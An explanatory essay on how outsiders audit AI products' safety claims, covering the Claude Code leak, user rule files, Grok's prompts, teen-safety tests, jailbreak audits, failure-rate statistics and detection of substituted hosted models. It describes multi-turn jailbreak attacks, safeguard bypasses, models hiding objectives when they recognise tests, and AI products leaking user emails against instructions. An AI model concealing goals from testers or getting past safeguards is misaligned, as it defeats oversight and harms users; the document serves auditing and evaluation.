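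In *The Claude Code Source Leak*, the developer Kim (2026) thought it reasonable to hide internal codenames but objected to an AI posing as a person. Scientific American asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply. In its statement about the packaging error, Anthropic explained how the code got out but did not address what readers had found in it.

Scientific American also reported that the program scans users' messages for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was frustrated. Kim told the magazine that this does not change how the model responds and looked to him like a measure of product quality. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, was more concerned about how a company later uses such a signal. Someone reading the code on a customer's machine can see that the program collects the signal, but not how Anthropic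 later uses the data, because that happens on Anthropic's own systems.

### Rules that users write for Claude Code

Undercover mode is an instruction to the model, so the program decides when to insert the text but cannot make the model obey it. Many users write safety rules in the same form, in a file called CLAUDE.md that Claude Code gives to the model along with the task. Anthropic clearly states that such instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but do not change what the program allows.

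Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many of these rules Claude Code could have enforced. The rules came from users, not Anthropic, so an unenforced rule is not a broken promise by the vendor. Yan searched GitHub on August 14, 2026, and collected 481 public projects with a CLAUDE.md file. A simple program split each file into lines and sentences and kept those containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not", which left 4,661 candidate rules.

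A language model then classified each candidate rule by whether breaking it could cause a security or privacy harm, and whether Claude Code already had a built-in control that could apply it without extra code. The model labeled 870 candidates as security rules and matched 144 of them (16.6%) to a control. Nearly all of the matches were to permission rules that deny an action or ask the user first.

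Yan counted a control as matching an instruction only if it covered the same action and target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and the person who has to approve it, without blocking many safe actions. "Never run npm publish", which forbids releasing a software package, has a match because a permission rule can block that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no match because permission rules check commands and file locations, not whether a file contains a password.

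Two security practitioners independently labeled the same 180 candidates without seeing the model's answers. Both considered 115 of them security rules, and for 111 of those they agreed on whether a control existed. After they resolved their disagreements, the estimated share of rules with a matching control was 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. The estimate was 14.3% under a looser standard that one of them had used, which required a control only to reach the right command or file.

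The gap between 16.6% and 4.4% comes from two kinds of error by the language model. The practitioners accepted only about 35% of its matches, which reduces the 144 matches to about 50. The model had also missed about a third of the security rules, so the true total was probably nearer 1,160 than 870. Fifty out of 1,160 is just over 4%. The model typically counted a control as a match when the control could block a command but could not express the rule's condition for blocking it. For example, a permission rule cannot check whether someone is publishing a package as part of a planned release.

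The result is good evidence that most of these rules work only if the model follows them, but the exact percentage is uncertain. More than half of the projects had no GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, so the sample may not represent large companies. The search for rule words also missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full. On a second collection of files, the language model found matches for 25.1% of the rules, but nobody checked those answers by hand. Some teams may also enforce their rules with extra scripts or automated tests that the study did not examine.

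Yan's most useful observation for buyers is that nothing in the file distinguishes an enforceable rule from a request. Rules that begin with "never" are not reliably more likely to have a control enforcing them than rules that begin with "always". If a supplier says that its agent never touches customer records, a buyer could ask whether a permission rule blocks access or the prohibition appears only in an instruction file. Yan suggests that agent software should show beside each rule whether a control enforces it.

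### Grok's published prompts

Some vendors publish their system prompts, the instructions they give a model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. It also promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

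The published prompts let outsiders check what xAI says it tells the model and when that text changed. After Grok posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025, readers could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and that it then deleted the line. But outsiders cannot use the repository to confirm xAI's promises about review and monitoring. An unauthorized change made only on xAI's servers would not appear there.

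xAI's own account of the July posts pointed to a further difficulty. It blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, active for 16 hours, which had made Grok more likely to echo extremist posts by X users. The software that assembles a prompt can add instructions or other people's posts to it. The model may then receive something quite different from the published file, even if that file is accurate.

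To compare the published prompt with the running one, an outsider has to extract the running text, usually by asking the model to repeat it. The programmer Simon Willison did this in July 2025 after users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The text he obtained contained no instruction to do so. xAI later attributed the searches to the model's reasoning, which drew on the fact that xAI had built it. Willison's check helped rule out an instruction in the prompt as the cause, but the text a model repeats can omit parts of its prompt or include invented ones. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of xAI's repository with the prompts in use over time.

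### The Forensic Statistical Tool

A DNA program used in New York's criminal courts shows how much more a full code review can reveal. The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool in 2010 to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. For each tested location in the genome, the program divides the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the mixture by its probability if an unknown person contributed instead. It then multiplies these ratios together to get an overall likelihood ratio.

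For more than five years, defense lawyers asked to have experts examine the code and were refused. In 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to disclose it to the defense in *United States v. Johnson*, a federal case in Manhattan. The defense's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the office had not disclosed, which removed a location from the calculation when the frequencies of the DNA variants detected there added up to at least 0.97.

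This could change the result considerably. The program multiplies its ratios, so removing a location has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. If three locations had ratios of 10, 5 and 0.1, the result would be 5. Removing the last one, which favors the suspect, would raise the result to 50. Removing a location with a ratio above 1 would help the suspect instead, so the direction of the effect depends on the sample.

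After the court allowed the code's public release, Adams and other researchers measured the function's effect by running the program with and without it on samples from the office's own validation study (Matthews et al., 2019, *The Right to Confront Your Accusers*). The function removed data in 104 of 439 samples, or 23.7%, and shifted results toward including people whose DNA was not in the mixture. Several of these researchers had worked for the defense, but because the code was public, others could repeat the calculation.

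The office had tested its tool and could cite a validation study, much as an AI vendor can cite a system card. The study did not reveal the extra step to the courts that relied on it in more than 1,300 cases. The expert needed the code to find the step, and the researchers then needed a working copy of the program to learn how much the step mattered.

### What client code leaves out

A similar review of Claude Code would cover less of the product. The Forensic Statistical Tool did its calculations in the code that Adams examined, but Claude Code sends most of its difficult decisions to models on remote servers. Anthropic says auto mode also uses a server-side check for prompt injection, which scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the content looks hostile. Someone reading the leaked client could not tell how well that check works or whether Anthropic had changed it. They also could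 not learn anything about the model's trained refusals, because the client did not contain the model's weights.

The March code is also old. Barbaste and colleagues still relied on it in July because they had no newer source, but warned that the current version, 2.1.206, might differ. That month, PC Format's *Anthropic potajemnie śledził część użytkowników Claude Code* (2026) reported the discovery of a hidden mechanism that identified some users who had Chinese proxy servers or links to Chinese AI laboratories. Anthropic confirmed the mechanism, described it as an experiment against abuse and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), and withdrew it after the disclosure.

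Products can also misbehave in ways that are hard to predict from reading the client's code. In November, Claessens (2026) reported in *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs* that Claude Code had sent users' personal email addresses to outside services without their permission and against their instructions. Anthropic had received warnings for several months before it acknowledged the problem and began to release fixes.

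Even if the published code is current and complete, the vendor may be running a different version, and a customer usually cannot detect the difference by reading the code. Reproducible builds and attestation can help connect published code to a running program, but both need the vendor's cooperation.

Access to client code is also becoming less certain. OpenAI and Mistral develop their coding clients in the open, as Google did with Gemini CLI. In June 2026, however, Google ended Gemini CLI service for ordinary consumers and moved them to Antigravity CLI, whose source it does not publish. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the new client's permission checks and sandbox in the detail that Barbaste and colleagues could for Gemini CLI.

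### Whether vendors should publish their safeguards

The main objection to publishing a safeguard is that attackers can study it too. OpenAI drew this objection in October 2025 when it released two safety classifiers, called gpt-oss-safeguard, with weights that anyone could download. The classifiers check whether a message complies with a policy the customer has written, so a company can change its rules by editing the policy, without training a new classifier.

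In *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), David Krueger of the Mila institute said that releasing the classifiers could help attackers as well as defenders, because it would make it easier to develop ways past them and similar classifiers. An attacker with a private copy can make as many attempts as they like without the vendor noticing. Researchers have also found that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so the harm may not be limited to companies that use OpenAI's tools.

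Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that there might be short-term harm but expected public scrutiny to produce stronger defenses over time. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers would succeed anyway. He said his group had accidentally found a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's 10-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex supports his point, since OpenAI had not published the monitor protecting that model.

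Trager shows that secrecy gives limited protection, but it still gives some. A vendor that keeps its classifier private can limit the number of attempts and suspend suspicious accounts. These measures hinder an attacker who needs many tries, but they don't work on a downloaded copy. The benefit Mavroudis expects also depends on vendors fixing the weaknesses researchers report and customers installing the corrected version.

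Publishing a classifier helps buyers most when they run it themselves. A hospital could download gpt-oss-safeguard, write a policy on patient records and measure how often the model misses a violation. The hospital would learn little about ChatGPT this way, because it could not confirm which classifier OpenAI runs there or what policy that classifier applies.

The objection is also much weaker for some parts of a safeguard than for others. An attacker gains a lot from a classifier's weights, but comparatively little from learning that a sandbox is off by default or that the vendor can disable a check remotely. Buyers need those facts, and they were among the most useful things readers learned from the Claude Code leak. Anthropic already lets users print the rules its auto-mode classifier applies while keeping the model on its servers. It could also publish the client's permission code without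 releasing the model, as OpenAI does for Codex.

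## Testing the product as a customer would

A black-box test requires only an account. It also covers safeguards that don't appear in client code, such as classifiers on the vendor's servers, because the tester sees how the whole product responds. Testers first decide which claim they are checking and what would count as a failure. They then open ordinary accounts, choose prompts that represent the use they care about, run each one several times, and record the product's version and the date.

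### Instagram's teen safety tools

One of the best-documented tests of this kind concerned Instagram, not a chatbot. In September 2024, Meta began enrolling teenagers in Teen Accounts, which it said would give their parents "peace of mind". Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, tested Instagram's safety tools in 2025 with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, published the results with other child safety organizations in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

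The testers took the claims they checked from a page on Meta's website that listed 53 safety features. They dropped four that were not mainly about safety and two that, for methodological reasons, they could not test. For each of the remaining 47, they wrote a scenario that specified which accounts to use and what Instagram should do if the feature worked as Meta described. In some scenarios, a teenager used the app normally. In others, the teenager tried to get around a restriction, or a stranger tried to reach the teenager.

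The testers set up Instagram teen accounts as a parent would when handing over a new phone, leaving every default in place, and tested them immediately and again two weeks later. They used the latest version of the app, noted the phone's operating system version and recorded the screen. They rated a feature red if it no longer existed or if they could get around it in under three minutes, yellow if it worked with a serious limitation, and green if it worked fully. Thirty features were rated red, nine yellow and eight green.

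Fairplay concluded that only eight features worked as advertised, but its marking scheme doesn't quite support this. A feature could be marked yellow because the user had to turn it on, or because it reduced a harm without preventing it, even if Meta had never promised more. The testers were judging whether each feature protected users well, as well as whether Meta had described it accurately. The red group includes nine features that the testers could not trigger and that seemed to have been discontinued. This makes Meta's page out of date, but it is different from a current safeguard failing.

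The clearest contradiction involved private messages. Meta had said adults could not message teenagers who did not follow them, but in March 2025 an adult test account did so. Meta appears to have fixed this later. Without a dated record, the company could have pointed to the fixed product and said the testers were wrong.

Meta said the findings misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, TribLive reported, and the San Antonio Observer quoted the company as calling them "dangerously speculative". That phrase would fit an estimate of how many teenagers had come to harm better than it fits screen recordings of a feature failing, and Fairplay explicitly did not attempt such an estimate. Fairplay had an interest in the outcome because it was campaigning for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that Meta opposed. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the passages that called for legislation.

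### Grok's image restrictions and Kids Mode

On January 14, 2026, X announced restrictions on Grok after users had made large numbers of sexualized images of women, and some of children, without their consent. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, described the purpose as preventing Grok from undressing images of real people. The changes were narrower than that purpose, as X blocked Grok from generating sexualized images in public posts on X and promised further restrictions where such content is illegal.

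Nine journalists tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, then asked for sexualized versions while telling Grok that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reports that Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 prompts between January 14 and 16, and for 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had also told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable.

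The second round was useful because the first began on the day of the announcement, when X might still have been introducing the restrictions. The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with samples this small, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. X and xAI did not tell Reuters whether they had changed anything between the rounds, and xAI repeatedly answered the agency's questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

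Reuters also ran identical or nearly identical prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which declined. This comparison makes the test much stronger, because it shows that the prompts were clear enough for a chatbot to be expected to refuse them. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of the user-generated Grok content it examined from mid-January. That finding is based on what users made, but it doesn't establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

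The restriction X announced on public posts had apparently had some effect, since Grok's public account was producing fewer sexualized images. The failures Reuters found were in the separate Grok chatbot. Anyone who took the announcement to mean that Grok would no longer undress real people was misled, but X could reply that it had promised less.

Grok's Kids Mode raises a similar question about what a safeguard covers. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested it between November 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Grok and @grok on X* (2026). The testers used free and paid accounts with ages from 13 to 17 in the iPhone app, on the website and on X. They avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers would not know.

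With Kids Mode on, Grok still produced sexualized images and had sexually explicit conversations. It also told a joke demeaning obese people to an account with a stated age of 14. A companion character intended for teenagers became less safe in long conversations and eventually began answering in the voices of adult characters. X and xAI had partly blamed the earlier deepfakes on "adversarial hacking", but that explanation does not fit these failures, which testers found through fairly ordinary use.

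In its announcement of the findings, Common Sense Media said that "Kids Mode doesn't work", but the assessment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. Stating an age under 18 in the app removed most of the adult companions and voice modes, so some restrictions worked. The assessment also relies mainly on examples rather than failure rates. Examples are enough to disprove a promise that Kids Mode blocks sexual content, but they do not show how often a teenager would encounter such content.

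### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published on August 18, 2026, promised "stronger built-in safety protections" and more controls for parents. The product is a set of prompts, classifiers and settings that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or believes belong to teenagers. Torney and Radesky published their questions about it on launch day, before they had tested it, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. The questions included how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one. Publishing them before testing made it harder for Torney and Radesky to pick the questions that produced the most striking result.

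Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers in July and early August. It repeated the same prompts from August 25 to September 28, for a total of more than 4,000, and reported the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Comparing results from before and after allowed the testers to check whether the protections were "stronger", which they could not have done with a single round. The weakness of this design, as the testers acknowledge, is that OpenAI may also have updated the underlying model between July and September.

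Three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts should lead ChatGPT to suggest a crisis resource. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets 95% as the minimum for recognizing clear disclosures of a crisis, because a miss can be fatal. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made, and it fell below 95% on three of the five most severe kinds of harm. These results fall short of the testers' standard, but they don't show that OpenAI misstated a figure, because OpenAI had not promised to reach 95%.

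The experiment on parental alerts comes closer to testing a specific promise. OpenAI says it notifies a linked parent in "limited high-risk situations", including conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent account, and played four fictional teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and all contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

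Accounts that the testers used for weeks did produce some alerts. Before the launch, one account received two alerts during 990 prompts, 541 of which the psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. The alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first such disclosure. After the launch, a different account received two alerts during 450 prompts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a particular message is. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, an earlier evaluation with a simulated teen account, had also raised concerns about delayed enforcement.

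OpenAI reviewed a draft and told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It then added this requirement to its help pages. The testers checked their records, found that some accounts had been linked for longer than that and others for less, and stood by their interpretation. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate".

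OpenAI's objection is reasonable for accounts linked for less than three hours, and Common Sense Media weakened its case by not saying how many there were. But the objection does not explain the missing alerts on accounts linked for longer. In raising it, OpenAI also confirmed a gap that parents could not have known about, because it documented the waiting period only after the test. The inference about account history is weaker, because the accounts that received alerts had been linked for longer and were also on paid plans, while the new accounts were free. Either difference might explain the result. Running the same conversations on free and paid accounts that had all been linked for a week would help show which one does.

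Some of OpenAI's claims held up. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and its Study mode usually guided students through a problem if they cooperated. Parents can schedule Study Hours, but a teenager can leave Study mode by deleting a short prefix from a message. Once testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI had not promised to keep teenagers in Study mode, though some parents may expect that. Its help pages accurately say that Study Hours control how new chats start.

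Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews. The funding evidently did not make this review lenient, since the group gave ChatGPT its worst rating and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product until it is safe.

### Attacks and circumvention

Most of these tests used prompts that an ordinary teenager or a mildly persistent user might try. Steel and colleagues instead simulated someone determined to get harmful material. Their Canadian audit covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and they took the categories of harm from Bill C-34, an online safety bill introduced in June 2026. They wrote ten objectives, such as getting advice on how to bully a child online, and pursued each in English and French up to three times on each system. In every attack, an AI model began with an innocent question and gradually steered the conversation toward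 the objective.

A second model, from a company the researchers were not auditing, graded the answers. A refusal scored zero. Otherwise the grader rated how specific and convincing the answer was, each from one to five, and combined the ratings into a score between zero and one. An attack counted as successful if it scored 0.75 or higher, which required at least four on both scales. The researchers used the same open-source attacker and the same grader throughout, so differences between the products could not come from a change in either.

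Of 420 attacks, 145 succeeded. This average of 35% conceals very large differences:

| Product | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Meta AI | No public interface at the time | 5% |

Only 2% of attacks on Claude succeeded through its developer interface, and Claude also refused reliably in its consumer app. Meta AI did well because a classifier often blocked the request before the model could answer. Two companies achieved low rates by different methods, so it is hard to argue that Gemini's rate was unavoidable.

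ChatGPT's app did better than its developer interface, but the two ran different models. The researchers tested GPT-5.3-chat through the interface, while the app mostly served a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5. They therefore could not tell whether the model or the app's extra safeguards made the difference. A parent deciding whether a child should use the app hardly needs to know which it was, but someone checking whether a filter OpenAI has advertised is effective does.

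The audit measured the products against the harms in a Canadian bill, not against anything the four companies had promised. A 67% success rate is worrying, but a critic can't use it to call a claim by Google false without finding a specific statement that it contradicts.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that covert prompts had triggered safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It said its testers then used common techniques to get around those safeguards and obtain information that could assist an attack.

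Whether such a result makes a vendor's claim false depends on the wording. If a company says only that its chatbot has safeguards, an initial refusal confirms the claim even if a workaround then succeeds. If the company says without qualification that the chatbot refuses dangerous requests, one verified counterexample refutes the claim. A claim that safeguards reduce misuse is harder to judge, because the tester would have to know how many people gave up after the first refusal.

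The effort a workaround took also matters. Fairplay's three-minute limit makes sense for a child-safety feature, which has to withstand casual attempts by teenagers. The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours of expert work to break the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, and a safeguard that holds out that long probably stops most people. But once someone publishes a working technique, everyone else can copy it in minutes, so a claim about resistance to attack needs a date, just as a claim about a default setting does.

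### Accuracy on a buyer's own data

Some safety claims give an accuracy figure, which a customer with good records can check directly. An older example is the Epic sepsis model, a program that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold it to hospitals and reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured by the area under the curve. This is the probability that the program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

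*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the program on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations.

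Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital does before using the program. Adjusting the alert threshold would have reduced either missed cases or false alarms while increasing the other. It would not have changed the area under the curve, 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap.

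In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the program. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the program rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which can mean that a doctor already suspects an infection. It also advised hospitals to train the program on their own patients before using it. The Michigan result describes an older version, but Epic's advice implies that accuracy at one hospital is a poor guide to accuracy at another.

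A one-time validation becomes less useful whenever the vendor changes the product, and a newer version is not necessarily safer. When Steel and colleagues tried a newer release of Gemini in their audit, it resisted their attacks no better than the earlier one.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a tester runs a product 300 times and it never fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because rare failures might not have come up. If the rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

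*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Finding no errors in 300 tests supports a claim that the error rate is under 1%. The healthcare company Pieces Technologies once advertised a rate of severe errors in its summaries of under 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 tests with no severe errors to support. If a doctor took ten minutes to check each summary, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years full-time. A vendor may have enough data to make such a claim honestly, but very few customers could check it by sampling.

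One failure does not refute a claim of "under 1%". A product that fails 0.5% of the time meets the claim, but has only about a 22% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. The tester would need to see at least seven failures in 300 tests to conclude with similar confidence that the rate is above 1%. If there are between one and six, the result is inconclusive, and the sensible response is to run more tests.

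The same arithmetic applies to the best result in the Canadian audit. Claude's developer interface failed once in 60 attacks, or about 2% of the time, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 8%. It was still clearly safer than the interfaces that failed 37 times in 60.

The calculation also applies only to the population from which the tester randomly drew the cases. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT completed 80 of 80 homework assignments after showing a reminder about Study mode, but all of them came from a geometry problem set and a history writing prompt. The result is strong evidence about those tasks but weaker evidence about chemistry. Random sampling also can't support a claim about attackers, because they search for the few prompts that work.

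It is also easy to run tests that aren't independent. If a tester runs 30 prompts ten times each, and the product answers a given prompt almost the same way every time, the 300 tests provide little more information than 30 would, and the bound is closer to 10% than 1%. Testers can use repeats to check whether the product is consistent, but they need new prompts to find out how widely its good behavior extends.

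Grading mistakes also loosen the bound. If the grader notices only two thirds of the failures, 300 tests with no recorded failures support an upper limit of about 1.5% on the failure rate. Steel and colleagues had people review the judged conversations to confirm that errors were infrequent. Common Sense Media had at least three experts review the quality of each crisis response, but did not calculate how often its raters agreed. The product must also stay the same during the test, and a customer cannot guarantee this when vendors can change the model without notice.

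### Properties a model could hide

More tests tighten the bound only if a faulty product has some chance of failing each one. By Seth and Sankarapu's argument, a model that conceals an objective whenever someone tests it has no such chance. Clean results are then equally likely with or without the objective, so no number of them is evidence for or against it.

The logic is sound for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but an imperfect one might reveal it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model with one would reveal it in 1% of tests. After 300 clean tests, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If such a model would never reveal its objective, the chance stays at 10%. Behavioral tests can therefore be good evidence against clumsy deception, but the tester has to assume how often a deceptive model would reveal itself and can't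 learn that rate from clean results.

Concealment also requires the model to recognize a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the standard laboratory procedure and reduced their emissions during it. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the cars on the road, without looking at their software. An AI model may likewise find tests that resemble ordinary use, run from a customer's account, harder to recognize than a well-known benchmark. But Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models could distinguish tests from real use. A model might also misbehave only in a situation that no tester thinks to create, such as when it controls a particular company's servers.

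Defenders of behavioral testing reply that aviation and medicine manage serious risks with test results and statistical limits. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, while nobody has comparable limits for advanced AI. This is a good reason to have less confidence in tests of AI than in tests of aircraft, but a less persuasive reason to ignore test results altogether, which they do not suggest. They want the law to state how much weight such evidence can bear, and they want testers to examine the model's internal workings as well.

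They admit that methods for examining those workings are not yet mature enough to settle the matter. They also say what would change their minds, such as evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release from behavior alone. Future results could therefore count against their position, which makes it more useful than a general warning that tests can be fooled.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioral tests for claims about capabilities, bias, and how a model copes with specified changes in its inputs. Their best example of tests that suit the claims being checked is AI Verify, Singapore's testing program, which breaks broad principles into specific tests and questions. But they think even these tests fall short on hidden objectives and deception.

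Customers can test most of the features that vendors market to families and businesses. For example, OpenAI has a rule that ChatGPT should not tell teenagers it has feelings. The rule is about what ChatGPT writes, so testers can find out how often ChatGPT breaks it by running enough well-chosen conversations. If OpenAI claimed that the model had no hidden aim of making teenagers dependent on it, the same conversations could expose such an aim but not rule it out.

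## Confirming that the system described is the system running

A product test or a copy of the code, such as the leaked Claude Code source, covers only one version of the product. To find out what a service is running now, outsiders can compare its answers with those of a copy they trust. They can also check signed records, generated by the hardware, of the software it has loaded.

### Llama 4 Maverick

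Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with open weights in April 2025. In the launch announcement, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, Meta's head of generative AI cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But the score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the version people could download.

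LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized this version to suit human preferences. LMArena ranked the released version below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found the released version in 32nd place.

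Meta had disclosed the difference in three words of its announcement, so the score was misleading but not invented. A leaderboard rank is not a safety claim, but a vendor could mislead customers in the same way by measuring a refusal rate on a special version of its model. LMArena could correct the ranking fairly easily because Meta had released the weights, which anyone else could also run to check the result.

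### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Many companies host open-weight models for a fee, but customers cannot see whether a host is running the developer's exact weights. A host can save money by quantizing a model (storing its parameters less precisely) or substituting a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for detecting such changes.

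The tester downloads the weights and runs them as a reference copy, then sends the same prompts several times to the reference copy and to the hosted service, using the same settings. The answers will vary even if the two models are identical, because models generate text partly at random. The tester therefore checks whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do.

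To measure this, Gao and colleagues take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they match. They average these counts over many pairs and calculate a distance:

distance = (average match within the reference answers) + (average match within the hosted answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

Suppose two reference answers match at 120 positions on average, and so do two hosted answers. If a reference answer and a hosted answer also match at 120 positions on average, the distance is zero. If they match at only 100, the distance is 120 + 120 − (2 × 100) = 40.

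Some distance between the two sets of answers will arise by chance. To estimate how much, the tester can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of these random ones, the tester concludes that the service does not match the reference. This threshold carries a 5% risk of wrongly flagging an honest host.

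In simulations with an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization. It also detected fine-tuning (further training) more than half the time, even after only one pass through 1,000 examples. This matters for safety because fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses through which nine companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven did not match the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every audit, and on one task its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team disclosed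 this connection and did not share the research with any of the companies before publication.

A failed test shows that the hosted answers differ from the reference but does not show why. The host may have quantized the model, added a system prompt, made a software error or substituted another model. A failure also does not establish that the service is less safe, although the developer's safety results may no longer apply to it. A pass shows only that the test found no significant difference on the prompts it used.

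### Partial substitution

A host can weaken the test by substituting another model only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from two large Llama models with answers from their quantized versions. When the quantized versions supplied 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. A host could also recognize well-known audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

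Simpler checks are no more dependable. A tester can ask the model what it is, but the host can use a system prompt to tell it to give a different name. A tester can also turn off the randomness and compare the answers with those from a local copy, but Cai and colleagues found that hosted services never exactly matched their local copies across 100 prompts, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The probabilities behind a model's word choices are stronger evidence, but many services show customers few of them or none.

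Honest hosts also choose different settings, usually without documenting them. They may discourage repetition, add a default system prompt or change the temperature, which controls randomness. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests a service by ranking each hosted answer among answers from the reference copy. If the service is genuine, its answers should be equally likely to land at any rank. But in *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies adjusted this test and Gao and colleagues' test to allow for honest hosts' settings. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a host that substituted 10% of its answers.

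TokenRhythm instead uses the reference copy to calculate how surprising each hosted answer is, compared with what the model would normally write. An honest host's settings tend to raise or lower how surprising all the answers are together, so TokenRhythm adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch as a whole looks typical. Answers from a substitute model still stand out after this adjustment. TokenRhythm counts the answers that score more than three standard deviations above normal and flags the service if there are more of these than an honest host's settings would produce.

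On 26 endpoints that the researchers classified as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then built batches in which another model supplied 10% of the answers of a supposed Qwen3.8-27B service. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and detected the substitution at these rates:

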